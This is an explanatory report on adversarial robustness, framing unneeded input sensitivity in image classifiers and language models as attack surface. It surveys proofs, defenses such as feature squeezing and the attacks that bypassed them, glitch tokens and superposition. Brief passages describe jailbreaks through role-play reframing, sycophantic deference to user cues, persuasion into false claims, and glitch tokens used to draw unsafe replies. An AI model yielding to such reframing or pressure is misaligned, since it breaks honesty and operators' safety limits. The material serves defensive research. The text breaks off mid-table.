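# Reducing a model's attack surface by limiting unneeded sensitivity to inputs

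## What input sensitivity is and why some of it counts as attack surface

Input sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when its input changes. A model that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has to respond to the animal's shape, but it may also respond to the texture of the sofa or a faint pattern in the pixels. A language model has to respond to the question, but it often responds to the questioner's hunches too. Most of the time these extra responses do no visible harm. But an attacker who finds one can use it to manipulate the output, so one line of thinking in AI security treats them as a liability. In this report, unneeded sensitivity means sensitivity to input features that the task does not require, or that the operator (whoever deploys the model) has not approved as grounds for changing the output.

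The reasoning comes from ordinary software security.

### Attack surface in software

The attack surface of a system is the set of ways in which an attacker's input can influence it. *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (Howard, 2003), written at Microsoft, starts from the premise that nobody can predict which flaws attackers will discover next, but attackers cannot exploit a flaw in a feature that is not running. Howard's later article, *Attack Surface*, gives the rule of thumb that a feature used by fewer than 80 percent of customers should be switched off and made easy to switch back on. Microsoft turned off more than 20 services in Windows Server 2003 on that basis.

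One of the features Windows Server 2003 disabled by default was Private Communications Transport, a protocol left over from the years when the United States restricted exports of cryptography. Hardly anyone still used it. In early 2004 Microsoft had to fix a security flaw in it. Windows Server 2003 contained the faulty code too, but attackers couldn't reach it in the default setup. The patch was critical for Windows 2000 web servers with encryption enabled, because they had the protocol switched on.

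Reducing attack surface also means limiting permissions. A report viewer that ran on Microsoft's web platform had a flaw that could have let attackers retrieve and delete files. Because the platform ran the viewer under an account with few privileges, attackers there could read files but not delete them.

Howard also tried to measure attack surface. He listed the routes that attackers had taken into Windows, weighted each from 0.1 to 1.0 according to the threat it posed, and arrived at scores of 348.9 for Windows 2000 and 173.9 for Windows Server 2003. He called this quantity "attackability" and distinguished it from vulnerability, since robbers will target a bank whether or not it has a weakness. He conceded that a product could route many functions through a single entry point and get a better score without being any safer.

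Users reach everything a chatbot can do through one text box, so counting entry points isn't a useful measure of its attack surface. We can instead measure sensitivity, meaning which features of the input can change the output, and by how much. A feature that affects the output unnecessarily is like a service that nobody uses, and the size of its effect is like the service's permissions. The analogy is loose in one way that matters for the remedies. An engineer can switch off an old protocol and leave the file system alone, but in a neural network the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) usually contribute to many responses, and none of the weights are labeled.

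### Measuring sensitivity

The basic measure of sensitivity is the gradient, which gives, for each input, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Training also uses a gradient, calculating how the model's error changes with each weight and then adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that an attacker can apply the same calculation to the pixels of an image to find how to change the image to increase the error.

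For a model with several outputs, the rates form a table called the Jacobian. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) measures sensitivity by the size of this table, ‖J‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If random noise of small variance ε is added to every input, the expected squared change in the output is about ε‖J‖². This is an average over random directions, whereas an attacker chooses directions deliberately.

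For a worst-case measure there is the Lipschitz constant: the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. In symbols, as Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, give the condition,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all inputs x₁ and x₂.

Converting yards to feet has a Lipschitz constant of 3, because an error of one yard in the input can never become more than three feet in the output. Squaring a number has no Lipschitz constant if the number can be arbitrarily large, because the curve keeps getting steeper. The gradient describes the slope at one point, whereas the Lipschitz constant covers every pair of inputs, including pairs that no user will ever enter. The exact value is very hard to compute for a neural network, so researchers settle for upper bounds.

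None of this fits text very neatly, because a word cannot change by 0.1. Researchers can instead run two prompts that differ in one respect and compare the answers. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses such a measure, the biased reasoning rate. It is the probability that the model picks a particular wrong answer when the user has suggested it, minus the probability that it picks the same answer when the user has suggested nothing. Like a gradient, this measures how much the output changes when the input changes, but only for one specific change of wording.

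### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and manipulation

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labels correctly until someone adds a faint pattern of noise. The classifier then confidently answers "gibbon," though a person still sees a panda. That fact belongs in the definition, and *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) includes it. The paper requires that the classifier's answer change while the answer of an "oracle," the process that supplies the correct labels (often a group of people), stay the same. Without an oracle, we can't distinguish an attack from a change that ought to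 alter the answer.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. For example, a tutoring assistant might refuse to give a student the answers to tomorrow's quiz, but provide the same answers when the student asks for them as a short play in which a teacher reads the answer key aloud.

Manipulation means moving a model's answer or action by pressure, framing or suggestion that gives no valid reason for the change. In an example from *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a user asks what 2 + 2 is, offers 5 as option A and 4 as option B, and mentions liking option A. The remark is a cue, text that points towards an answer without giving evidence for it. Tone alone can matter. In tests of 18 models, *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that commands such as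 "Don't forget that the capital of France is London" were significantly more persuasive than other ways of stating the same belief. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which sustained persuasion led language models to assert that the Earth is flat.

### A worked example

A very small classifier can show how unneeded sensitivity helps an attacker. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. One input matters for the task, and it has weight 1 and, in this example, value 1. A hundred other inputs have weight 0.1 each and were always 0 in the training data. With those inputs still at 0, the score is 1 × 1 + 100 × (0.1 × 0) = 1, so the answer is yes.

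Suppose an attacker can change every input by up to 0.1. Lowering the needed input takes 0.1 off the score. Lowering one of the others from 0 to −0.1 takes off only 0.01, but lowering all hundred takes off 1. The score falls to 1 − 0.1 − 1 = −0.1, and the answer flips to no. If the hundred unneeded weights had been set to zero beforehand, the same attack would have lowered the score only to 0.9. Setting them to zero would not have changed the score on any training example, because those inputs were always 0 in the training data.

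If distance means the largest change to any single input, the Lipschitz constant of this classifier is the sum of its weights, which the repair reduces from 11 to 1. An attacker who needed to move the inputs by a little over 0.09 now needs to move them by more than 1. If distance means straight-line distance instead, the constant falls only from about 1.41 to 1. How much the repair seems to achieve therefore depends heavily on which changes one expects the attacker to make.

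Random noise would hardly have revealed the problem. If each input randomly moves up or down by 0.1, the small effects mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.14. An attacker can shift it by 1.1 with changes of the same size by choosing their directions so that the effects add up. A model can therefore pass a test with noisy inputs and still be very vulnerable to attack.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general form of this arithmetic in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs, weights of average size m and a permitted change of ε per input, an attacker can move the total by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs even if ε stays the same. They tested this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised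 the error rate to 99%. Deep networks usually start training with smaller weights when they have more inputs, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proved that, for many standard designs, the summed size of the gradients before training grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) gave an early statement of the idea in machine learning in *Feature Squeezing*. They observed that input spaces are "often unnecessarily large" and proposed shrinking them, for instance by reducing the number of colors a pixel can take. Their system compares the model's outputs on the original and squeezed images and treats a large difference as a sign of attack. This worked well against attackers who did not know about the defense.

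### Two meanings of "unneeded"

The hundred inputs in the example were unneeded in a strong sense, because the training data never exercised them. Training changes a weight of this kind in proportion to the value of its input, so if the input is always 0, the weight stays near its starting value unless some separate pressure shrinks it. The sensitivity that remains is unexercised sensitivity. Something similar happens in real networks. Novak and colleagues traced paths through the space of possible images and found that trained networks were much less sensitive to input changes near their training images than far from them. Their evidence covers average sensitivity in simple, fully connected image classifiers, so it makes unexercised sensitivity plausible but doesn't show that attackers mainly rely on it.

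Whether other sensitivity is unneeded is a matter of judgment. The model uses it, perhaps to good effect, but the operator has not approved it as a reason to change the output. Deferring to a user's stated guess is the obvious example. In image classifiers, an example is reliance on "useful, non-robust features", which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) defines as patterns that help predict the right label on ordinary images but stop helping once an attacker can perturb them.

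Researchers do not always distinguish features the oracle does not need from features that are useless to the classifier. Wang and colleagues call a feature unnecessary if the oracle does not need it. They proved, under some assumptions about continuity and distance, that one such extra feature is enough to deprive a classifier of guaranteed robustness, however accurate it is. In their illustration of this result, though, the extra feature rises and falls with the needed one, so it could well be useful to the classifier. *DeepCloak* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) uses the same notion of an unnecessary feature in a method that masks features inside a network.

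A change to the worked example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that in training the hundred extra inputs had been 0.1 whenever the right answer was yes and −0.1 whenever it was no. Take a case where the right answer is yes but the needed input is missing and reads 0. The extra inputs now contribute 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 and get the answer right. An attacker can still flip the answer by moving every input by a little over 0.09, the same amount as before. But setting the extra inputs' weights to zero would now leave the classifier with a score of 0, which favors neither answer.

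Whether a sensitivity is desirable depends on how the model is used. According to *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, a chat assistant should adapt more to its user's beliefs than a system meant to stick to established knowledge and resist misinformation. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that explicitly framing a prompt to support or challenge a view shifted the answers of every model it evaluated, while implicit framing had a much weaker effect. That shift may be useful to someone preparing for a debate, but not to someone checking a fact.

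A remedy for one kind of unneeded sensitivity may not work for the other. Deleting weights that the training data never used will not stop a model from deferring to a user's guess, because the weights that process the guess also process the rest of the question and are active on every prompt. Training a model to disregard such guesses relies on examples of them, so it does not directly change responses that none of the examples trigger. Capping the whole model's sensitivity would affect both kinds, but it would also affect the responses that the task needs.

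### Where people part

The oldest dispute is over whether the sensitivity that attackers exploit is really unused. Adversarial examples might exploit accidental quirks in a model, or patterns that really do predict the label. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that an image built to fool one model often fools others too. This would be odd if each model had its own quirks, but predictive patterns would explain it. The answer determines whether removing the sensitivity leaves the model's performance intact, as in the first version of the worked example, or makes it worse, as in the second.

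People also differ on how to limit sensitivity. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) calls control of the Lipschitz constant a "mathematically sound remedy" for the weaknesses of transformers, the design behind today's language models. Others prefer to remove parts of the network, train it on the worst inputs an attacker can find, or train it to ignore particular cues.

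Much of the evidence for the older methods comes from image classifiers and from changes too small to notice, whereas a jailbreak may replace a whole paragraph. It is therefore unclear how far the gains extend to language models. Han and colleagues describe jailbreaks and deference to users as "failures of *invariance*," cases where added content changes an answer that should have stayed the same. That description also fits the altered panda image, but a method that fixes one problem may not fix the other.

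Removing too much sensitivity makes a model less useful. Howard remarked that a computer running no code would be extremely secure but not very useful, and Wang and colleagues made the same point about a classifier that no attacker can fool because it gives the same answer to every input. The practical danger is a milder problem called excessive invariance, in which the output stays the same when a change in the input should have changed it. For example, a model that has learned to ignore a user's guess about the answer must still use the correction when the user corrects a number in the question.

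## The view that excess sensitivity is left over from training

A color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and almost every possible list would look like static. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways. A network still has weights for every direction in which the numbers could vary, including those in which its training images never do. On one account, much of the sensitivity that attackers exploit lies in these unused directions. The weights there start at random values, training never corrects them, and they affect the output only when an input is unlike any real image. If so, removing them should not hurt the network's performance on real images.

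The hundred idle inputs in the worked example are a small case of this. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that under certain conditions, ordinary training leaves some of the initial randomness in a simple neural network's weights. Earlier proofs had established that networks with random weights are easy to fool, but those proofs didn't cover trained networks.

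### The proof, step by step

Their network has d inputs and one layer of m hidden neurons. Neuron i multiplies the inputs by its weights wᵢ, adds the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network then adds up the neurons' outputs, each multiplied by a number uᵢ that is either 1/√m or −1/√m:

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x)

The model's answer is the sign of N(x). Training changes only the wᵢ, which start as random draws from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, and leaves the uᵢ fixed. All the data lie in a subspace with d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ directions at right angles to it. For example, if d is 3 and the data all lie on a tabletop at height zero, ℓ is 1 and the unused direction is height.

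The proof begins by rotating the space so that every data point has zeros in its last ℓ coordinates. This is valid because the random starting weights have no preferred direction, so the rotation doesn't change their distribution.

Gradient descent changes wᵢ by some multiple of each example x, so the weight on a coordinate that is always zero never changes, as with the idle inputs in the worked example. The last ℓ coordinates of every wᵢ therefore keep their initial values, no matter how many examples there are or how long training lasts.

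If a data point x₀ activates k of the m neurons, the gradient of the output at x₀ is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over those k neurons. The off-subspace part of this sum contains only the weight coordinates that training never changed. These coordinates affected neither training nor which neurons x₀ activates, so they are still independent random draws. Each of the ℓ off-subspace coordinates of the sum has variance k/(md), so the expected squared length of the off-subspace gradient is kℓ/(md).

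A sum of many random squares rarely falls far below its expected value. The chance that this one falls below half is at most e^(−ℓ/16), and otherwise

‖off-subspace gradient at x₀‖ ≥ √(kℓ / 2md).

The bound depends on k/m, the share of neurons that are active, and ℓ/d, the share of directions that the data leave unused. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784. Suppose 698 directions are unused and half the neurons are active. The gradient is then at least √(0.5 × 698/784 × 0.5), or about 0.47, and the chance that it is smaller is about 1 in 10¹⁹. If the gradient stayed constant, an attacker could cancel an output of 1 by moving the input about 2 units. An image whose pixel values are all around 1 has a length of about √784, or 28 units. With a hundred times as many pixels and the same two fractions, the attacker would still need only about 2 units, but the image would be about 280 units long.

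### One perturbation for every input

The slope may change as the input moves, because neurons switch on and off. Melamed and colleagues therefore also constructed a perturbation that provably flips the answer. If the answer is positive, the attacker adds the leftover weights of all neurons with negative uᵢ, subtracts those of all neurons with positive uᵢ, and moves the input in the resulting direction.

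Each neuron responds to its own leftover weights in proportion to their squared length, which is about ℓ/d. The other neurons' leftover weights point in unrelated directions, and their combined effect is only about √(ℓm)/d. If ℓ is much larger than m, the neuron's own term is larger, so the move raises the inputs of all the negative neurons and lowers those of all the positive ones, and the output falls until its sign changes. If the output was already negative, the attacker moves the opposite way.

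An attacker can compute the direction once and reuse it on every input in the subspace, changing only how far each input is moved.

The guarantee applies only to networks with few hidden neurons relative to the number of unused directions. It requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which allows at most three hidden neurons for 784 inputs and 698 unused directions. A network with 100 hidden neurons would need more than 64,000 unused directions. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a limitation of their proof technique, and their experiments with wider networks also found decision boundaries close to the data. The lower bound on the gradient doesn't require this condition.

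### Shrinking the leftovers

If the off-subspace weights keep their starting values, smaller starting values should make the model less sensitive off the subspace. Melamed and colleagues proved that when the weights start with standard deviation β, the off-subspace gradient is very likely to be at most β√(2kℓ/m). With the usual β of 1/√d, this upper bound is only twice the lower bound. Reducing β to 1/(d√2) lowers the upper bound to 1/√d, which is about 0.036 for 784 inputs. To cancel an output of 1, the attacker would then have to move about 28 units off the subspace, which is the length of the image itself.

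The other remedy is L2 regularization, a penalty during training on the sum of the squared weights. At every step it multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. Fitting the data counteracts this shrinkage for useful weights but not for leftover ones, which shrink by a factor of (1 − ηλ)^T after T steps. If η is 0.02 and λ is 0.005, the leftover weights halve about every 6,900 steps. After about 37,000 steps they are as small as they would have been with the reduced starting values.

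The model's output on points in the subspace doesn't depend on the leftover components, so deleting them, as some kinds of pruning try to do, would leave that output unchanged. Regularization does affect it somewhat, because it also shrinks the weights that the task needs.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after projecting the images onto 32 dimensions. With smaller weights, attackers had to move an image farther, whether they could move it in any direction or only in directions the data didn't use. But the smaller weights barely reduced the network's vulnerability to attacks confined to the 32 dimensions that the data did use.

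### How many directions real images use

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a dataset varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 of MNIST's 784 components account for 90% of the variance, which leaves the 698 unused directions mentioned above, and that 153 account for 95%. For CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs with 3,072 values each, 98 components account for 90% and 216 for 95%.

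These figures make it plausible that real networks have a lot of leftover sensitivity. But the theorem requires that the data not vary at all outside the subspace, and here the remaining directions still carry 10% of the variance, so training does adjust the weights there, though only weakly. Low-variance directions may also be useful, since a faint pattern might still help to tell a cat from a dog, as the rival account based on useful features would predict. Finding out whether the excess sensitivity can be removed without hurting performance requires removing it and measuring the effect.

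### Feature squeezing and its bypass

Xu and colleagues proposed a defense called feature squeezing. In its most drastic form, it reduces a grayscale pixel's 256 possible values to two by rounding each pixel to black or white. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the change has no effect because both values round to 0. On MNIST, this rounding raised a classifier's accuracy from 0% to 100% against an attack that made limited changes to many pixels.

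Rounding does little against an attacker who changes a few pixels drastically. Against such attacks, Xu and colleagues used median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median value in a small window around it. For color photographs, they added a filter that averages similar patches from across the image.

Xu and colleagues' detector scores from 0 to 2 how much the classifier's outputs differ between the original and squeezed images. It flags an image if the largest difference across the squeezers exceeds a threshold, which they chose so that the detector would flag no more than 5% of the legitimate training images. They tested it with up to eleven attacks per dataset, all by attackers who didn't know about the defense. ImageNet, the third dataset, contains larger photographs.

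| Dataset | Accuracy without squeezing | Accuracy with 2 × 2 median smoothing | Detection rate for successful attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 89.3% | 85% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 69.7% | 65.4% | 86% | 8.3% |

Smoothing barely affected accuracy on digits but lowered it by four to six percentage points on photographs, so the photograph classifiers had been using some of the detail it removed. The detector avoids this loss by taking its answer from the original image, but it raises some false alarms. Detection rates also varied by attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 21% of successful attacks by the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest and simplest. Xu and colleagues suspected that this method's larger changes to the image survived the squeezing.

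Attackers who knew about the defense did much better. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, searched for images that fool the classifier both before and after squeezing, so that the predictions agree and the defense doesn't flag the image. Rounding gives an attacker no gradient to follow, so they restarted the search from many random points and kept the images that still fooled the classifier after rounding. They succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried. On CIFAR-10 the defense forced them to make larger changes, with an average straight-line distance of 0.60 instead of 0.21, but these were still very small. On average, their altered images scored lower than the originals on the measure used to flag images (0.168 against 0.225).

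Xu and colleagues replied that He's team had attacked an earlier version with a looser threshold. Against the final MNIST detector, the same attack succeeded 68% of the time, and only 1% of the time if no pixel could change by more than 0.3. Randomly varying the cutoff between black and white reduced the success rate from 68% to 17%, although an attacker who planned for several cutoffs raised it to about 47%.

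Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, then defeated the final detector without tailoring their attacks to it. Some standard attacks have a setting for how confidently the classifier must be wrong, which Xu and colleagues had set to 10. Raising it to 40 increased one attack's success rate on MNIST from 24% to 97%, and raising it to 70 increased the same attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 100%. The MNIST result doesn't refute the reply, because the attack changed some pixels by almost the full range. But another attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, and its largest change to any pixel averaged only 0.07. The squeezers had removed a lot of fine detail, but the classifier was still wrongly sensitive to what remained.

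### Barely trained tokens in language models

Language models have a close counterpart to the leftover weights. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Developers usually build the vocabulary from a separate, smaller collection of text. If a string is common in that collection but almost absent from the model's training data, its embedding gets almost no training.

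Researchers call such a token a glitch token because it can make a model hallucinate, produce garbled text or fail to repeat the string it has just read. The best-known example, " SolidGoldMagikarp", comes from the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), the main study of the problem, is named after it. Land and Bartolo didn't find the token among GPT-2's own confirmed glitch tokens, but they did find it in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's vocabulary but were trained on different data.

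Land and Bartolo found these tokens by looking for signs that training had missed them. If a token never appears in the input, only weight decay changes its input embedding, shrinking it steadily as L2 regularization does in Melamed's network. An unusually short embedding may therefore mean that the token was never trained. In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, training does affect unused tokens. Every step makes the model less likely to output tokens that were not the right continuation, which pushes the embeddings of all unused tokens in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused and looked for others that pointed the same way.

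They then took the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and prompted the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. To check the shortlist, they ran the same test on all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo, a model with public training data. The full test confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which were on the shortlist. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) describes another method, which looks for glitch tokens by how they cluster together among the embeddings. It produced few false positives but found only 63% of the glitch tokens on average.

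Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of the tokens in a model's vocabulary are severely under-trained. A major cause is a mismatch between the data used to build the vocabulary and the data used to train the model. Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 such tokens in the largest GPT-2 model and 200 in GPT-J, but only 10 in GPT-NeoX, whose developers built the vocabulary from the model's own training data.

The parallel with Melamed's theorem is limited because shrinking leftover weights solves the problem there, while shrinking a token's embedding does not. A weight of zero contributes nothing to the output, but a token with a near-zero embedding still takes the place of a word that the model needed, and models with such embeddings still fail on those tokens. The remedy has to keep such tokens out of the model's input or train the model on them properly.

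Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, removed one large group of rare tokens. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging fragments that often occur together. The fragment " includ", for instance, was a step on the way to " include" and " including", and had little use once those existed. Such leftovers made up 4% to 10% of the English vocabulary in the six tokenizers they studied. Their method splits each leftover and recombines the pieces, so that " corruptions" changes from " cor" and "ruptions" to " corruption" and "s". Without retraining, the models kept their overall performance and handled misspelled text better. This is good evidence that some leftovers in language models can be removed with little or no loss of performance.

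The method of removal matters, though. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) first tried deleting the merge rules that produce glitch tokens. In two models this fixed 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal ones, so the total number of faulty tokens rose. Without the fragment "rastructure", for example, the tokenizer could no longer assemble "Infrastructure". Tang and colleagues then left the tokenizer alone and replaced each glitch token, just before it reached the model, with a sequence of normal tokens that spelled the same text. They chose each sequence by testing how well the model handled it. This fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average across ten models and broke no normal ones, because it never changed them.

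The repair also made the models safer. When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the original models gave unsafe replies 23.4% of the time and the repaired ones 6.1%. The requests were worded identically, so the difference came from how the tokenizer had encoded them. But Tang and colleagues define glitch tokens much more broadly than Land and Bartolo do, as any token that a model cannot repeat, spell or count the letters of. These make up 12% to 20% of each vocabulary. A model may well miscount the letters of a word it has seen many times, so many of these tokens probably aren't left over from training.

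Developers could also avoid creating the leftovers. *From Where Words Come* (2026) traced 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a coding model, to variable names and parts of them, and recommended reducing the influence of large code repositories on the vocabulary. *MUTANT* (2025) found far fewer under-trained tokens when the last tenth of the vocabulary came from multi-word phrases. But the problem persists. Tang and colleagues cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

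### What the account leaves out

The theorem applies to data on a flat subspace and a two-layer network in which only one layer is trained. If real images lie on a curved surface instead, the unused directions differ from one image to the next, and a weight that is unaffected by training on one image may change during training on another. Melamed and colleagues list the curved case as an open problem. They saw the same pattern in a five-layer network with every layer trained, but the training data were seven points on a line.

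Some troubling behavior has causes other than too little training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found groups of ethically concerning words that stood out in the output weights of a small Qwen model, which implies that they appeared often in its training data. Deleting the weights that training left unexercised would therefore not remove those words.

The largest gap concerns jailbreaks in ordinary language. The student who asked the tutoring assistant for the quiz answers as a short play used only common words. The weights that process this request, like those that process a user's guess, are in constant use, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Deleting them would also take away the assistant's ability to write plays. One could still call the model's compliance left over in a looser sense, because safety training may never have covered that combination of words.

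## The view that the sensitivity is in use

One view is that attackers exploit patterns the model relies on to get ordinary inputs right. If so, a model that resists attack has to be either less accurate or larger. If attackers instead mainly exploit weights that training never corrected, developers can remove the sensitivity without hurting performance.

### Learning from mislabeled images

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a paper from a team at MIT, argues that the patterns attackers exploit do predict the right label. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and a feature f turns an image x into a number. The feature is useful if y · f(x) is above zero on average. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. In the second version of the worked example, each of the hundred extra inputs is 0.1 for yes and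 −0.1 for no, so y · f(x) is always 0.1. An attacker who can move each input by 0.15 can lower this to −0.05, so that the input points to the wrong answer. Ordinary training doesn't discourage a model from using such inputs, because they reduce its errors as well as any others do.

To test whether real images contain features like this, the team built a training set in which a model could learn the right answer from almost nothing else. For each image in an ordinary classifier's training set, they picked a new class, changed the pixels very slightly until the classifier assigned the image to that class, and relabeled the image to match. A photograph of a dog might be labeled "cat," though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new classifier on the altered images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

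| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. The altered images labeled "cat" had little in common except a faint pattern that pushed the first classifier towards "cat." Learning that pattern helped a second classifier recognize cats in unaltered photographs, so the pattern must also be present in ordinary photographs of cats rather than being a quirk of the first classifier.

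The last row of the table shows the harder test, in which every class had a fixed replacement label. All the dogs might be labeled "cat," for example, and all the cats "deer." A classifier that learned from the visible shapes would get every normal photograph wrong, because it would have learned to label a dog's shape "cat." The new classifier still got 43.7% right, so it had learned the faint patterns even though it could have learned the shapes instead.

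One objection is that the second classifier just copied the first, which is called distillation. In a reply published with *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, the team pointed out that the experiment also works when the two classifiers have different designs, so the second can't be reproducing the first one's weights. It could be copying the first one's features, but they argued that this would produce a good classifier only if those features were useful, as they had claimed.

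The result also helps explain why an image that fools one model often fools others. The team trained five network designs on the relabeled images. Attacks on the original classifier most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those images.

The MIT team also built the reverse training set, which left out these features and kept only those that an attack-resistant model used. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this on CIFAR-10. Training on the filtered images raised accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2% under a weak attack that could change each pixel by 3/255 of its range. But accuracy on normal images fell from 94.1% to 84.5%. Some of that loss may come from the filtering process, which produces odd-looking images.

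Even training on the filtered images didn't protect the new classifier against stronger attacks. At a perturbation size of 8/255, its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the attack-resistant model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took a similar gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough. Crawford and colleagues found instead that the classifier went back to using non-robust features, because robust features are partly made of them. If so, developers can't simply filter the unwanted patterns out of the data.

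### Superposition

The experiment shows that some exploitable features are useful, but it doesn't show how a network stores them or why small changes to many of them can add up. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of those lists. A layer that outputs two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles, so it can store a third feature only if the directions overlap. Overlap works well if each feature is usually absent, because then few features are active at once to interfere with one another. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, scores a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens using the 4,096 numbers from its last layer.

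Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features, in directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer holds the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. The network reads the third feature by measuring how far this sum extends in the direction v₃. The overlap between any two of the directions is cos 120°, or −0.5, so the reading is

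a₃ − 0.5a₁ − 0.5a₂.

An attacker who raises the first two features by 0.2 each lowers the reading of the third by 0.1 each, or 0.2 in total, without changing the third feature itself. If the third feature has a strength of 0.25 and the other two start out absent, its reading falls to 0.05. A network that ignores readings below 0.1 would then miss the feature. With three dimensions, the directions could be at right angles, and the reading would stay at 0.25.

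More features make this worse. If a hundred other features each overlap the target by 0.1, pushing each by 0.05 shifts the reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. The hundred small weights in the worked example added up the same way, but setting those to zero did no harm. These overlaps exist because the layer is also storing other features, so removing them means storing fewer features or adding dimensions.

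### Does more superposition make a model easier to attack?

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed. It predicted that robust models would perform worse, since they would have to represent fewer features. Its claims about how far superposition explains attacks on real networks were tentative.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct all 100. In some training sets every feature was always active, and in others each was active only a tenth of the time. Networks stored more features when the features were active less often. Gorton and Lewis then shifted each input by 10% of the average input length, in a direction chosen to increase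 the reconstruction error. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs.

They also tested the relationship in reverse. Networks trained to withstand attacks stored fewer features, and in the pair they compared, the features overlapped about half as much. The evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is indirect because they couldn't set the amount of superposition themselves. A tool that splits a layer's activity into separate features worked better on attack-resistant versions of the network.

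*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026, first posted in 2025) uses a task whose right answer can be computed for any input. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network has to compress this information into a layer with only a few dimensions. Because the right answer was always known, the researchers could check that an attack had fooled the network and hadn't just changed the right answer. The table gives the share of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack.

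| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
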